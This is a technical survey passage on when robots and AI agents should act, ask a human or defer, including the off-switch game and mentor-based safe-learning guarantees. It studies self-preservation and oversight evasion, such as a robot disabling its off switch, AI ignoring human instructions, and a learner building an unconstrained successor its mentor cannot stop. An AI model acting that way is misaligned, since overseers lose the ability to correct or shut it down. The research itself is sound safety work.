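The *value of information* is how much the robot's expected utility rises if it learns something before it decides, not counting any utility lost in finding out. When *p* is 0.005, the expected utility is 4.95 if the robot crosses without asking and 9.95 if it first learns whether there is a hazard. The value of information is therefore 5, which is more than the 1 unit of utility the robot loses by asking. If there were nobody to ask, the robot would cross, since 4.95 is greater than 0.

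The robot might also be able to check for hazards itself. If a closer look carries a penalty of 0.2 and reveals half of all hazards, with no false alarms, looking is the best choice when *p* is between 0.0004 and 0.0016. Below that range the robot should cross, and above it the robot should ask. But if the person misses one hazard in ten, staying put is better than asking once *p* exceeds about 0.08.

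These calculations depend on the robot being able to predict the effects of its actions, but researchers seldom test this ability directly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, examined 64 benchmarks for software agents and robots and found that only five explicitly assess it.

### When the model leaves out the hazard

If the robot's model includes no live cables or other hazards on the floor, then *p* is zero. Crossing is worth 10 and asking is worth 9, so the robot never asks. The value of information is zero because, in the model, no answer could change the decision. Maximising expected utility therefore doesn't solve the open-world problem, even when the robot calculates correctly.

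A designer could reserve some probability for hazards nobody has listed, but this helps only if the reserve grows in unfamiliar situations. A fixed reserve above 0.001 would make the robot ask every time, and a smaller one would never make it ask about a floor that otherwise looks safe. Adjusting the reserve requires a detector of the kind described in the previous section, and the detector's errors would carry over to the reserve.

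Dietterich's research project, which Kumar describes, started from this problem. According to its summary, expected utility can deal with known unknowns, but for unknown unknowns the system should first make sure that its actions avoid unsafe outcomes, and only then maximise utility. The project also proposed that systems track as many variables as possible, including ones with no obvious bearing on the task, because an unexpected side effect may show up in any of them.

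### Planning for the worst case

Suppose engineers know only that *p* is between 0 and 0.01. Under a *worst-case rule*, the robot scores each option by its lowest expected utility over that range. Crossing scores −0.1 and asking scores 8.9, so the robot asks. Only the upper limit matters here, and the robot asks whenever that limit is above 0.001.

If the floors are all alike and none has a hazard, the robot has to ask about roughly 3,000 of them before it can be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.001. The total penalty for those questions would equal the penalty for three accidents. If the robot then moves to a building where its experience may not apply, it has to start again.

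A wider range doesn't always lead to more questions. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, asking scores −1 in the worst case, because the robot loses a point for asking and then has to stay put anyway. Staying put without asking scores 0, so the most pessimistic robot does that and learns nothing. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which pessimism this extreme did more harm than good.

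Their own rule is milder. Like Bengio and colleagues' method, their idealised learner weights hypotheses about the world by Bayes' rule. It takes the most probable hypotheses, in order, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold such as 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst case under those hypotheses. In the flooded-lane example, the shallow and stalling hypotheses had weights of 90% and 8%, so a car with a 95% threshold would consider only those two, while one with a 99% threshold would also have to consider the hole in the road.

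Because a pessimistic learner avoids anything new, Cohen and Hutter add a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for it. The learner estimates how well the mentor would do, and the more this exceeds the worst-case estimate of its own performance, the more likely it is to hand over the decision. It asks for help in order to perform better, while pessimism keeps it safe. Cohen and Hutter prefer this to having a mentor watch and intervene, because a person who would never cause a disaster through their own actions may fail to recognise the steps that lead to one.

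Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never be the first to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. Either its mentor causes it first or it never happens. Designers don't have to describe the event, but it has to belong to a class they fix in advance. This is an attractive way to avoid unforeseen disasters, but it equally stops the learner from being the first to cause welcome events. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the learner's hypotheses. A large enough set of hypotheses makes this assumption almost harmless, but then no computer can do the calculation, and Cohen and Hutter can only hope that approximations will keep the guarantee.

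### Safety first, utility second

Under the rule in Dietterich's project, a designer might set a limit of 0.0005 on the probability of an accident. If *p* is 0.0008, crossing has a slightly higher expected utility, but *p* exceeds the limit, so the robot asks instead.

The difference is greater when nobody is available to help and the job is valuable. If crossing gains 1,000 instead of 10, a robot that maximises expected utility will accept any hazard with a probability below 50%, while the safety limit stays the same.

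Someone has to choose the limit, though, with no obvious way to do so. The strict version avoids the choice by letting no gain, however large, make up for any increase in risk. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends preferences of this general kind. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good matches the value of the other. If the person on call never makes a mistake, a strictly safety-first robot asks whenever *p* is above zero, even at one in a billion. It would keep asking questions of people who could be doing something else.

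Neither version of the rule helps if the model leaves out the hazard, because the estimated risk is then zero, which satisfies any limit. Dietterich's project therefore combined the rule with anomaly detection.

### Refusing to answer until knowledge suffices

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that doesn't have to guess. For each input, it must either answer within a set margin of the truth or reply "I don't know". If it replies "I don't know", it then observes the right answer, perhaps with some random error. The probability that it ever gives an answer outside that margin must be below a chosen limit. The number of times it says "I don't know" must also have a limit, even if an adversary chooses the inputs.

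The first example is a program looking for the cheapest of three routes. Each stretch of road has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the program isn't given the weights. Driving one route shows that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these data perfectly. A program that used them would take the same route forever, although a cheaper one exists.

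A "knows what it knows" program uses only what follows from the data. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must have a cost of 2, the difference between the two costs it has seen, but a stretch with features (0, 0, 1) could have any cost. The program tries one, finds that its cost is 0, and so discovers the lowest-cost route. Li and colleagues designed the method for exploration, so their program assumes the best about an unknown road and drives down it. If the road might have a live cable across it, the program should respond to the same "I don't know" by asking somebody.

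One general method is to keep every hypothesis that fits the data and answer only when they all agree. Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least one hypothesis. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one customer starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 customers, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 379 times before it can predict every evening whether there will be a fight. A learner that memorised what happened with each group of customers might need more than a million evenings.

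Other problems can't be learned as efficiently. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) give essentially this example. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and exactly one combination is dangerous. A learner that may never be wrong has to say "I don't know" to every new combination until it meets the dangerous one, which could mean saying it 1,048,575 times. A learner that always answered "safe" would make one mistake and then know the answer.

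With the costs assigned to the robot, those questions would cost over a million, while the mistake would cost 1,000. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes "knows what it knows" learning as the special case in which a mistake has infinite cost and a refusal has finite cost. An infinite cost makes sense for a catastrophe, an error that nobody can repair afterwards, but it would make the robot ask far too many questions to avoid a dented bumper.

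Sayedi and colleagues show that, for any set of *H* hypotheses, allowing a learner a single mistake reduces the maximum number of "I don't know" answers from *H* − 1 to about √(2*H*). With about a million hypotheses, that is fewer than 1,500. Their learner gives the majority answer of the remaining hypotheses when the minority is small, and answers "I don't know" otherwise. If the majority is wrong, only the small minority is left to check.

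The framework also assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses. If it isn't, the hypotheses may all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give it with confidence. The learner can discover the problem only if an observation contradicts them all. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem, and *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011), which extends their work, calls it a major limitation.

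### Being unsure what people want

In the wet-floor example, the robot knew what counted as a loss and was unsure only about the floor. A system can also be unsure about its goal, which may give it a reason to let people correct it. Without such a reason, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so almost any goal gives a capable machine an incentive to avoid being switched off.

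*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when to act or ask, using a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

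Suppose the robot gives probability *q* to the action being worth 10 to the person, and otherwise the action is worth −10. The person knows which it is and always decides correctly. The expected utilities are

acting: 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

waiting: 10*q*

Waiting beats acting by 10(1 − *q*) and beats switching off by 10*q*, so it is the best choice unless the robot is completely certain, in which case it gains nothing by waiting. This is the value of information again, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is best whatever the robot believes, as long as it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

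People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 10*q* − 1, which beats acting only when *q* is below 0.9. The robot therefore defers as long as it is more likely than the person to be wrong. If using the person's attention also lowers the value of waiting by 1, as in the wet-floor example, the robot stops deferring when *q* reaches 0.8.

Sometimes we don't want a robot to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's estimate of what it should do is fairly good and the toddler's isn't, so we wouldn't want the toddler to be able to switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly certain makes the same calculation and ignores an adult who is right. It has the same problem as the robot that assigns zero probability to a cable being live.

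A robot that has no idea what people want can't choose a sensible action to propose, so designers can't just make it as unsure as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Objections to the off-switch game

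Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a particular pattern of human error and, for that part of the analysis, a bell-shaped curve for the robot's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions as unrealistic, works out what the robot does, and finds that the general conclusion still holds. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the robot learns from preferences the person communicates, also warns that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain and knows that the person is irrational.

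A more serious problem is that the person is the robot's only source of information in the original game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs there, and then decide whether to act. A robot that can read everything a person has written has such a source.

Machines arguably shouldn't always obey. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Milli and others showing that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. This is true if the robot has inferred those preferences correctly, which a person who sees it ignore an instruction can't easily check.

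*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI assistant may not defer to a person even when that person is perfectly rational. In one example, a person wants the assistant to delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

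| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks "May I run the code?", the person's best policy is to agree only on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the person never makes a mistake.

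The question leaves out what the person needs to know. If the assistant could say which version the code was for, the person could make every decision correctly, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that the assistant can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best assistant defer less often. A system in an open world may be unable to pass on everything, because it may have no way to express the relevant fact.

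### Distrusting a stated reward

Designers often tell a robot what they want by writing a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a score. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that the robot should treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants and consider the conditions the designer had in mind when writing it.

In their example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on land with only dirt and grass, and her reward function doesn't mention lava. If the robot then comes to some lava and follows her function literally, it may drive straight in.

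With *inverse reward design*, the robot asks which true reward functions would have led Alice to write the one she did. It assumes that she was likely to choose a function that produced good behaviour in her tests:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the tests)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means the robot assumes Alice is better at writing reward functions. Suppose the true penalty for driving on lava could be 0, 10 or 1,000. The tests contained no lava, so all three penalties fit Alice's function equally well and the robot learns nothing about which is right, though it does learn a good deal about dirt and grass.

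A robot that is uncertain about the reward but plans with the average would behave just like a robot that was certain of that average. If lava could be either good or bad, the average could be close to zero and the robot might drive into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a worst-case rule, which makes the robot go around the lava.

They tested this on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava. When the robot could directly observe the terrain type, it reliably avoided the lava. It also did better than a literal robot when it received only 50 numbers describing each square, none of which was a label for lava. The results were worse when a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets first labelled the terrain. The classifier could easily label a lava square as a target, and the robot's caution about unfamiliar terrain is of little use when that terrain is labelled as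 something familiar.

The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. If the robot measures rewards against staying where it is, it tends to stay there when it is very unsure. Measuring rewards against typical behaviour in the tests worked best in the simulation, where the new maps closely resembled the old ones. This choice might work less well in a completely different environment.

A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer follow-up questions instead. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea. Its system chooses pairs or sets of reward functions for the designer to compare, so that each answer is as informative as possible. The system substantially outperformed the original method in new environments.

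Such questions can only cover differences that the robot can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot described terrain by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour, and its possible reward functions were all weighted sums of these amounts, probably none of them would come close to what Alice wants. The robot could then ask her to compare any number of these functions without finding the right one.

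## What can be guaranteed for a learner that may ask for help

Suppose a robot has two buttons and has never pressed either. One locks in high reward for the rest of the robot's life, and the other locks in low reward. The robot can find out which is which only by pressing one, and by then it is too late to change. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It means that no learner can be sure of doing well if it starts with no knowledge and relies on trial and error.

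Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the argument precise with two imaginary worlds. In the first, action *a* always gives a reward of 1, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. The worlds look identical before the first choice, so a learner has the same probability *p* of choosing *a* in both. That choice leaves it with a reward of 0 forever with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second, and at least one of these is 50% or more.

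Researchers usually judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much worse it does than its mentor or another reference policy. Most proofs that regret stays low avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that the learner can recover from any error, or that somebody resets it after each attempt. Others compare the learner only with the best it could do from where it already is. By that standard, a robot that has pressed a button with disastrous, irreversible results is doing as well as it can, because none of its later actions make any difference. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to meet such standards in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

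The remaining options are to tell the learner in advance what is dangerous, as designers do with a shield, or to let it ask a mentor. The earlier wet-floor calculations showed when a single question is worth asking, but a guarantee has to cover a whole run of decisions, perhaps a million.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. At each step, it observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff for a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of these payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

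The usual theory adds payoffs instead, and requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero. A learner that made 1,000 mistakes in a million steps would do very well by that standard. But if each mistake carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the learner would survive them all with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the difference between two products:

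regret = P(the mentor's actions avoid catastrophe throughout) − P(the learner's actions avoid catastrophe throughout)

The goal is for both this total and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer.

This kind of guarantee measures the learner against its mentor, so the learner's safety depends on the mentor's. If the mentor would survive with 99% probability, a regret of 0.06 means that the learner survives with 93% probability. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can find an almost perfectly safe mentor for a high-stakes job, it may be better not to give the job to a machine.

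The learner never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. It might notice that a catastrophe has happened, but it can't observe that an action it survived had a 1% chance of causing one.

### Copying an answer from a similar situation

A robot seldom meets exactly the same situation twice, so the mentor's answers help only if they carry over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this *local generalization*. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the chance of surviving action *a* in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two situations *x* and *x*′,

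|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′).

The left-hand side is the effect of doing in *x* what the mentor did in *x*′. If the constant *L* is 1 and *x* and *x*′ are 0.004 apart, copying the mentor's action reduces the chance of surviving that step by at most 0.004.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that treats size as an ordinary number, but they argue that a better description would place the two spots far apart. The learner only needs to know how far each new situation is, by that better description, from the ones it has asked about. It doesn't need the description itself.

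Local generalization is therefore a plausible assumption, but it is hard to use. Almost any mentor could be described in a way that satisfies the assumption, but the learner needs distances that match that description. In practice, those distances would have to come from something like the novelty detectors discussed earlier, and would inherit their errors.

### A perfect mentor isn't enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that asking for help can fail even with local generalization. For any learner whose rate of asking shrinks towards zero, there are problems in which the learner will almost certainly not survive, although the mentor is certain to.

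The proof describes each situation by one number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other carries a slight risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at both ends. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so the learner can't use an answer from one section to infer the safe action in another.

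Take a million steps, 10,000 sections and *L* = 1. Each section is 0.0001 wide, so local generalization allows the wrong action a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, at the midpoint. The average over the section is 1 in 40,000. A learner that has asked in only a few sections has to guess in the others and is wrong half the time, which makes its average risk about 1 in 80,000 per step. Its chance of surviving the whole run is then roughly

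(1 − 1/80,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−12.5 ≈ 0.0000037,

or four in a million. The general bound in the proof is much looser. For these numbers it only shows that the chance of survival is below about 46%, but it too falls to zero as the run gets longer.

In this example, the learner could have saved itself by asking once in every section, which would take only 1% of its steps. The theorem still holds because the number of sections can depend on how many questions the learner is prepared to ask. If it asks at most *q* questions in *T* steps, the proof uses about √(*qT*) sections, which gives 10,000 for a learner that asks 100 questions. A learner that asks 10,000 questions would face 100,000 sections and have about a one in three chance of survival. That chance is far better than four in a million, but it also approaches zero as the run gets longer, unless the learner keeps asking on a fixed share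 of its steps.

Using as many sections as possible would not make the problem harder. With a million sections, the wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 2 million, so even a learner that always chose it would have a 61% chance of surviving.

The learner fails even if it knows *L* and sees the complete list of situations in advance, because the mentor's behaviour has no pattern.

### When the mentor's policy has a pattern

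Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity by the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible combination of answers is given by some policy in the class.

For example, suppose the mentor brakes whenever the gap ahead is shorter than some distance unknown to the learner. The mentor could either brake or drive on at any single gap, but it would never brake at one gap, such as 50 m, and drive on at a shorter one, such as 30 m, so the VC dimension is 1. In the example with 10,000 sections, the mentor can give any combination of answers across the sections, so the dimension is 10,000.

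A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are *smooth*, which means that they don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary can choose the exact situations, the result requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This is a much stronger condition. Even the braking rule fails it if distances can be arbitrarily precise, because an adversary can always choose a distance between the longest one known to require braking and the shortest one known not to.

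The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and then repeats three steps:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and finds out which action that candidate recommends.
3. It looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor gave that same action as an answer. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it asks the mentor. If not, it takes the action.

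The first two steps limit how often the learner is wrong, and the third limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues describe this as following an ordinary learning algorithm most of the time and asking for help when the situation is unfamiliar.

The rates depend on how many numbers describe a situation (*n*). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner has a regret of *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) over *T* steps and asks *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) questions. Over a million steps in two dimensions, it takes about 16 wrong actions with a threshold of 0.004. If *L* is 1, these actions reduce its chance of survival by at most 16 × 0.004, or about 0.06. It asks about 250,000 questions, because the first step of its algorithm sends a random quarter of all its decisions to the mentor.

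In ten dimensions, the regret is 0.52 and the learner asks 720,000 questions, because high-dimensional spaces take far more answers to cover. To have an answer within about 0.1 of every situation, a learner might need 100 answers in two dimensions but 10 billion in ten. The learner therefore has to accept answers from much further away, so the threshold rises to about 0.27. Reducing the regret to 0.1 would take a run of 10²¹ steps, and the learner would still ask for help on about a third of them.

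A longer run has a lower total risk because designers set the threshold for the length of run they expect, and they make the learner more cautious from the start when they expect a longer run. The total risk of a run already under way doesn't fall as it continues.

These figures illustrate how the bounds scale, and a real system might do better or worse. An image network may describe a picture with a thousand numbers, each of which counts as a dimension. With that many dimensions and a million steps, the same formulas give a regret of 0.99 and a question on nearly every step. Real images may vary in far fewer ways, but the bound does not reflect this.

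### Being useful as well as safe

A useful robot has to deliver parcels as well as avoid catastrophe, and its actions affect which situations it meets next. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to this case. They run the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. Under this comparison, if the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner goes to Hell, the learner loses reward relative to the mentor at every later step.

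The proof divides the learner's regret into two parts. One comes from being in worse situations than the mentor would have reached, and the other from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in those situations. The second part is small because the learner nearly always does what the mentor would do, or something almost as good.

The first part is harder to prove. The learner never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and one run satisfies the guarantee for every payoff function that meets the local generalization condition. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving from one situation to another, and show that the learner ends up in much the same situations as the mentor. The world's responses must also meet a local generalization condition, meaning that copying an answer from a nearby situation must lead to nearly the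 same range of next situations.

The total regret is then at most *T* + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, which is small enough that the average loss per step approaches zero. Ignoring constants again, and with a best possible reward of 1, the average loss per step over a million steps is 0.10 in two dimensions, with 100,000 questions, and 0.53 in ten dimensions, with 534,000 questions. The newer algorithm asks fewer questions than the older one, but in two dimensions its bound on the risk of catastrophe is weaker, at 0.10 instead of 0.06.

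Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for a world with infinitely many states, no resets and irreversible errors. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a very large list of candidate policies and perfect measurements of distance, and it assumes the learner can observe everything relevant. They suggest that starting the learner with a set of recorded answers could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

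### Working out what the mentor would never do

Kosoy's learner works from a finite list of hypotheses rather than measuring distances. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state.

The learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and for a fixed number of steps follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action can't be a trap, as long as the true hypothesis is among them. If not, the learner lets the mentor act and updates its probabilities.

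This solves the two-world problem with one question. Under the first hypothesis the mentor would never choose *b*, and under the second it would never choose *a*, so neither action passes the check and the learner asks the mentor. The mentor chooses *a*, which rules out the second hypothesis, and from then on the learner can choose *a* by itself.

The learner can also outperform its mentor. If a mentor takes the best action only one time in 20 but never enters a trap, the learner can work out which actions are safe from the mentor's choices and which are best from the rewards. The learner of Plaut and colleagues has no such guarantee, because it only tries to match the mentor.

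If we consider only how far ahead the learner plans, Kosoy's bounds for about a million steps are a regret of 0.03, where 1 means losing all possible reward, and about 32 questions. But the worst-case regret also grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses raised to the power of 1.5. With ten hypotheses, this multiplies the 0.03 by about 32, giving a bound of about 1, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee would become useful for a learner that planned much further ahead, but only if the number of hypotheses stayed small.

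### Avoiding what has never happened

The proof of Cohen and Hutter's theorem shows how a pessimistic learner can avoid being the first to cause an event that nobody has described to it.

Suppose a robot has never driven into an open lift shaft. If the learner considers enough hypotheses, one of them describes a world that is identical to the true one until the robot drives into a lift shaft, and that gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until that happens, this hypothesis fits the data exactly as well as the truth, so no amount of data can make it less plausible relative to the truth. Any plan that leads into the shaft is therefore worth zero in the worst case, and the same argument applies to any other event that hasn't happened yet. The learner then picks another plan, and if every plan is worth zero, it asks its mentor.

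If the learner considers hypotheses with a combined weight above β, the probability that this protection ever fails is at most

(1 − β)/(initial weight of the twin).

If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, designers need a β of 0.99999999 to be 99% sure that the learner won't be the first to cause the event. A learner that pessimistic also has to consider many other twins, including ones that predict disaster the first time it takes a new corridor. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which gives the true world, and therefore its twins, more weight before the learner takes over.

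The learner eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. However, Cohen and Hutter don't show how quickly either happens, so their theorem allows the learner to do badly for any length of time first.

They also show that the learner does more than imitate its mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two harmless actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 1/2. However pessimistic the learner is, it chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run.

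### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect more simply. The learner still maximises expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner believes that a reward of −*L* is also possible, where *L* is large. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot.

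Before each step, unless a mentor is already in control, the learner predicts how much reward it can expect from its best plan, giving less weight to rewards further in the future. If the prediction is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. Suppose *L* is 999 and the learner gives probability *q* to a reward of −999 forever. Its prediction is at most

(1 − *q*) − 999*q* = 1 − 1,000*q*,

which falls to −1 when *q* is 0.002. A 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is therefore enough to bring in a mentor. The learner also hands over at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn from what its mentors do.

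The safety theorem covers any event that a program could recognise from the history of observations and actions. The learner can't rule out that everything will be terrible once such an event has happened for the first time, and it gives this possibility more probability when the event is simpler to describe. If the shortest description of an event takes *K* bits and *L* is at least 2^(*K*+*C*), where *C* is a fixed constant, the learner never causes the event before one of its mentors does. This is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's result, which holds only with high probability. Once mentors have caused the event often enough, the learner may cause it too.

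Under the capability theorem, the learner's expected reward is close to or above that of its best mentor in all but about *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 exceptions in a million steps.

The constants matter because *L* appears in both theorems. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an *L* of at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, before allowing for *C*. But the bound on lost reward grows with the square of *L*, and even when *L* is only 999, it gives no information until the run has lasted more than 10²⁰ steps. The learner may do far better than this bound, and Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments to test whether designers can balance safety against performance.

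The mentors also have to work for a long time. Suppose the learner weights a reward 100 steps away about a third as much as an immediate one. Under the theorem's schedule, by the millionth step it alternates between acting alone for about 100 steps and following a mentor for about 230, so mentors still make some 70% of the decisions. Their share falls to about a quarter after a billion steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that their learner, like Cohen and Hutter's, avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve anything its mentors can't. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original learner might be unable to stop the successor.

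### Which assumptions hold in an open world

All these guarantees need a good mentor, but they differ in what else they assume.

| | What the learner's hypotheses must include | What the mentor must be like | Does it need a measure of similarity? | Can a computer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, both papers | The mentor's policy, in a class simple enough to learn | Safe, because the learner only matches the mentor | Yes, and it must be exact | Yes, but slowly |
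| Kosoy | The true world and the mentor's behaviour, in a finite list | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | No | Yes, for a short list |
| Cohen and Hutter | The true world and the mentor's policy, possibly in infinite lists | Never causes the event | No | Only with very simple hypotheses |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | The true world, among all those a program could simulate | Never causes the event | No | No |

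An open world most directly threatens the requirement that the true world be among the learner's hypotheses. If none of Kosoy's hypotheses allowed for a live cable on a wet floor, the learner could cross without asking. Ebtekar and Cohen largely avoid this by including every world that a program could simulate, but as a result no computer can run their learner. They hope that neural networks can approximate it, because some researchers think such networks have a similar preference for simple explanations. An approximation might well be useful, but their theorems wouldn't cover it.

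Plaut and colleagues' method needs no model of the world, which is an advantage when nobody can write one. It relies instead on distances between situations, so if a floor with a live cable looks the same to the robot as a safe floor, the robot will reuse the answer it was given about the safe floor.

In all of these models, the mentor's choice depends only on what the learner has observed, apart from chance. They don't allow for a mentor who might see the cable when the robot can't, although such extra knowledge is a good reason to ask. If a person crosses one floor but refuses to cross another that looks identical to the robot, the person has no policy that the robot could learn. The safety theorems about new events have the same limit, because they cover only events that a program could recognise from the learner's own observations and actions. The person could still protect the robot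 if it asked about such floors every time, but the guarantees are for learners that ask less and less often.

A safe mentor may also be harder to find than it seems. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the situation left by earlier actions. A careful driver never stops on a level crossing, so people would reasonably call that driver safe. But if a self-driving car stops on the crossing behind a queue of traffic and only then asks the driver for help, the driver faces a problem that careful driving had always prevented.

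## How well robots and language-model agents ask for help

The learners in the previous section either need more computation than any machine has or ask more questions than most people would answer. Roboticists have tried a simpler method that needs only a few hundred past cases with known answers. It gives a weaker guarantee, but it runs on real robots.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it for robots that plan with a language model. In their example, somebody tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model may confidently choose the metal bowl and start a fire. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

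1. The language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

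Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids the problem that a long sentence tends to get a low probability even when it describes the right action.

### Setting the threshold

A model that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often than that, so designers can't rely on its probabilities as given. *Conformal prediction* uses past cases with known answers to set the threshold for keeping an option, so that the options kept include the right one as often as the designer requires.

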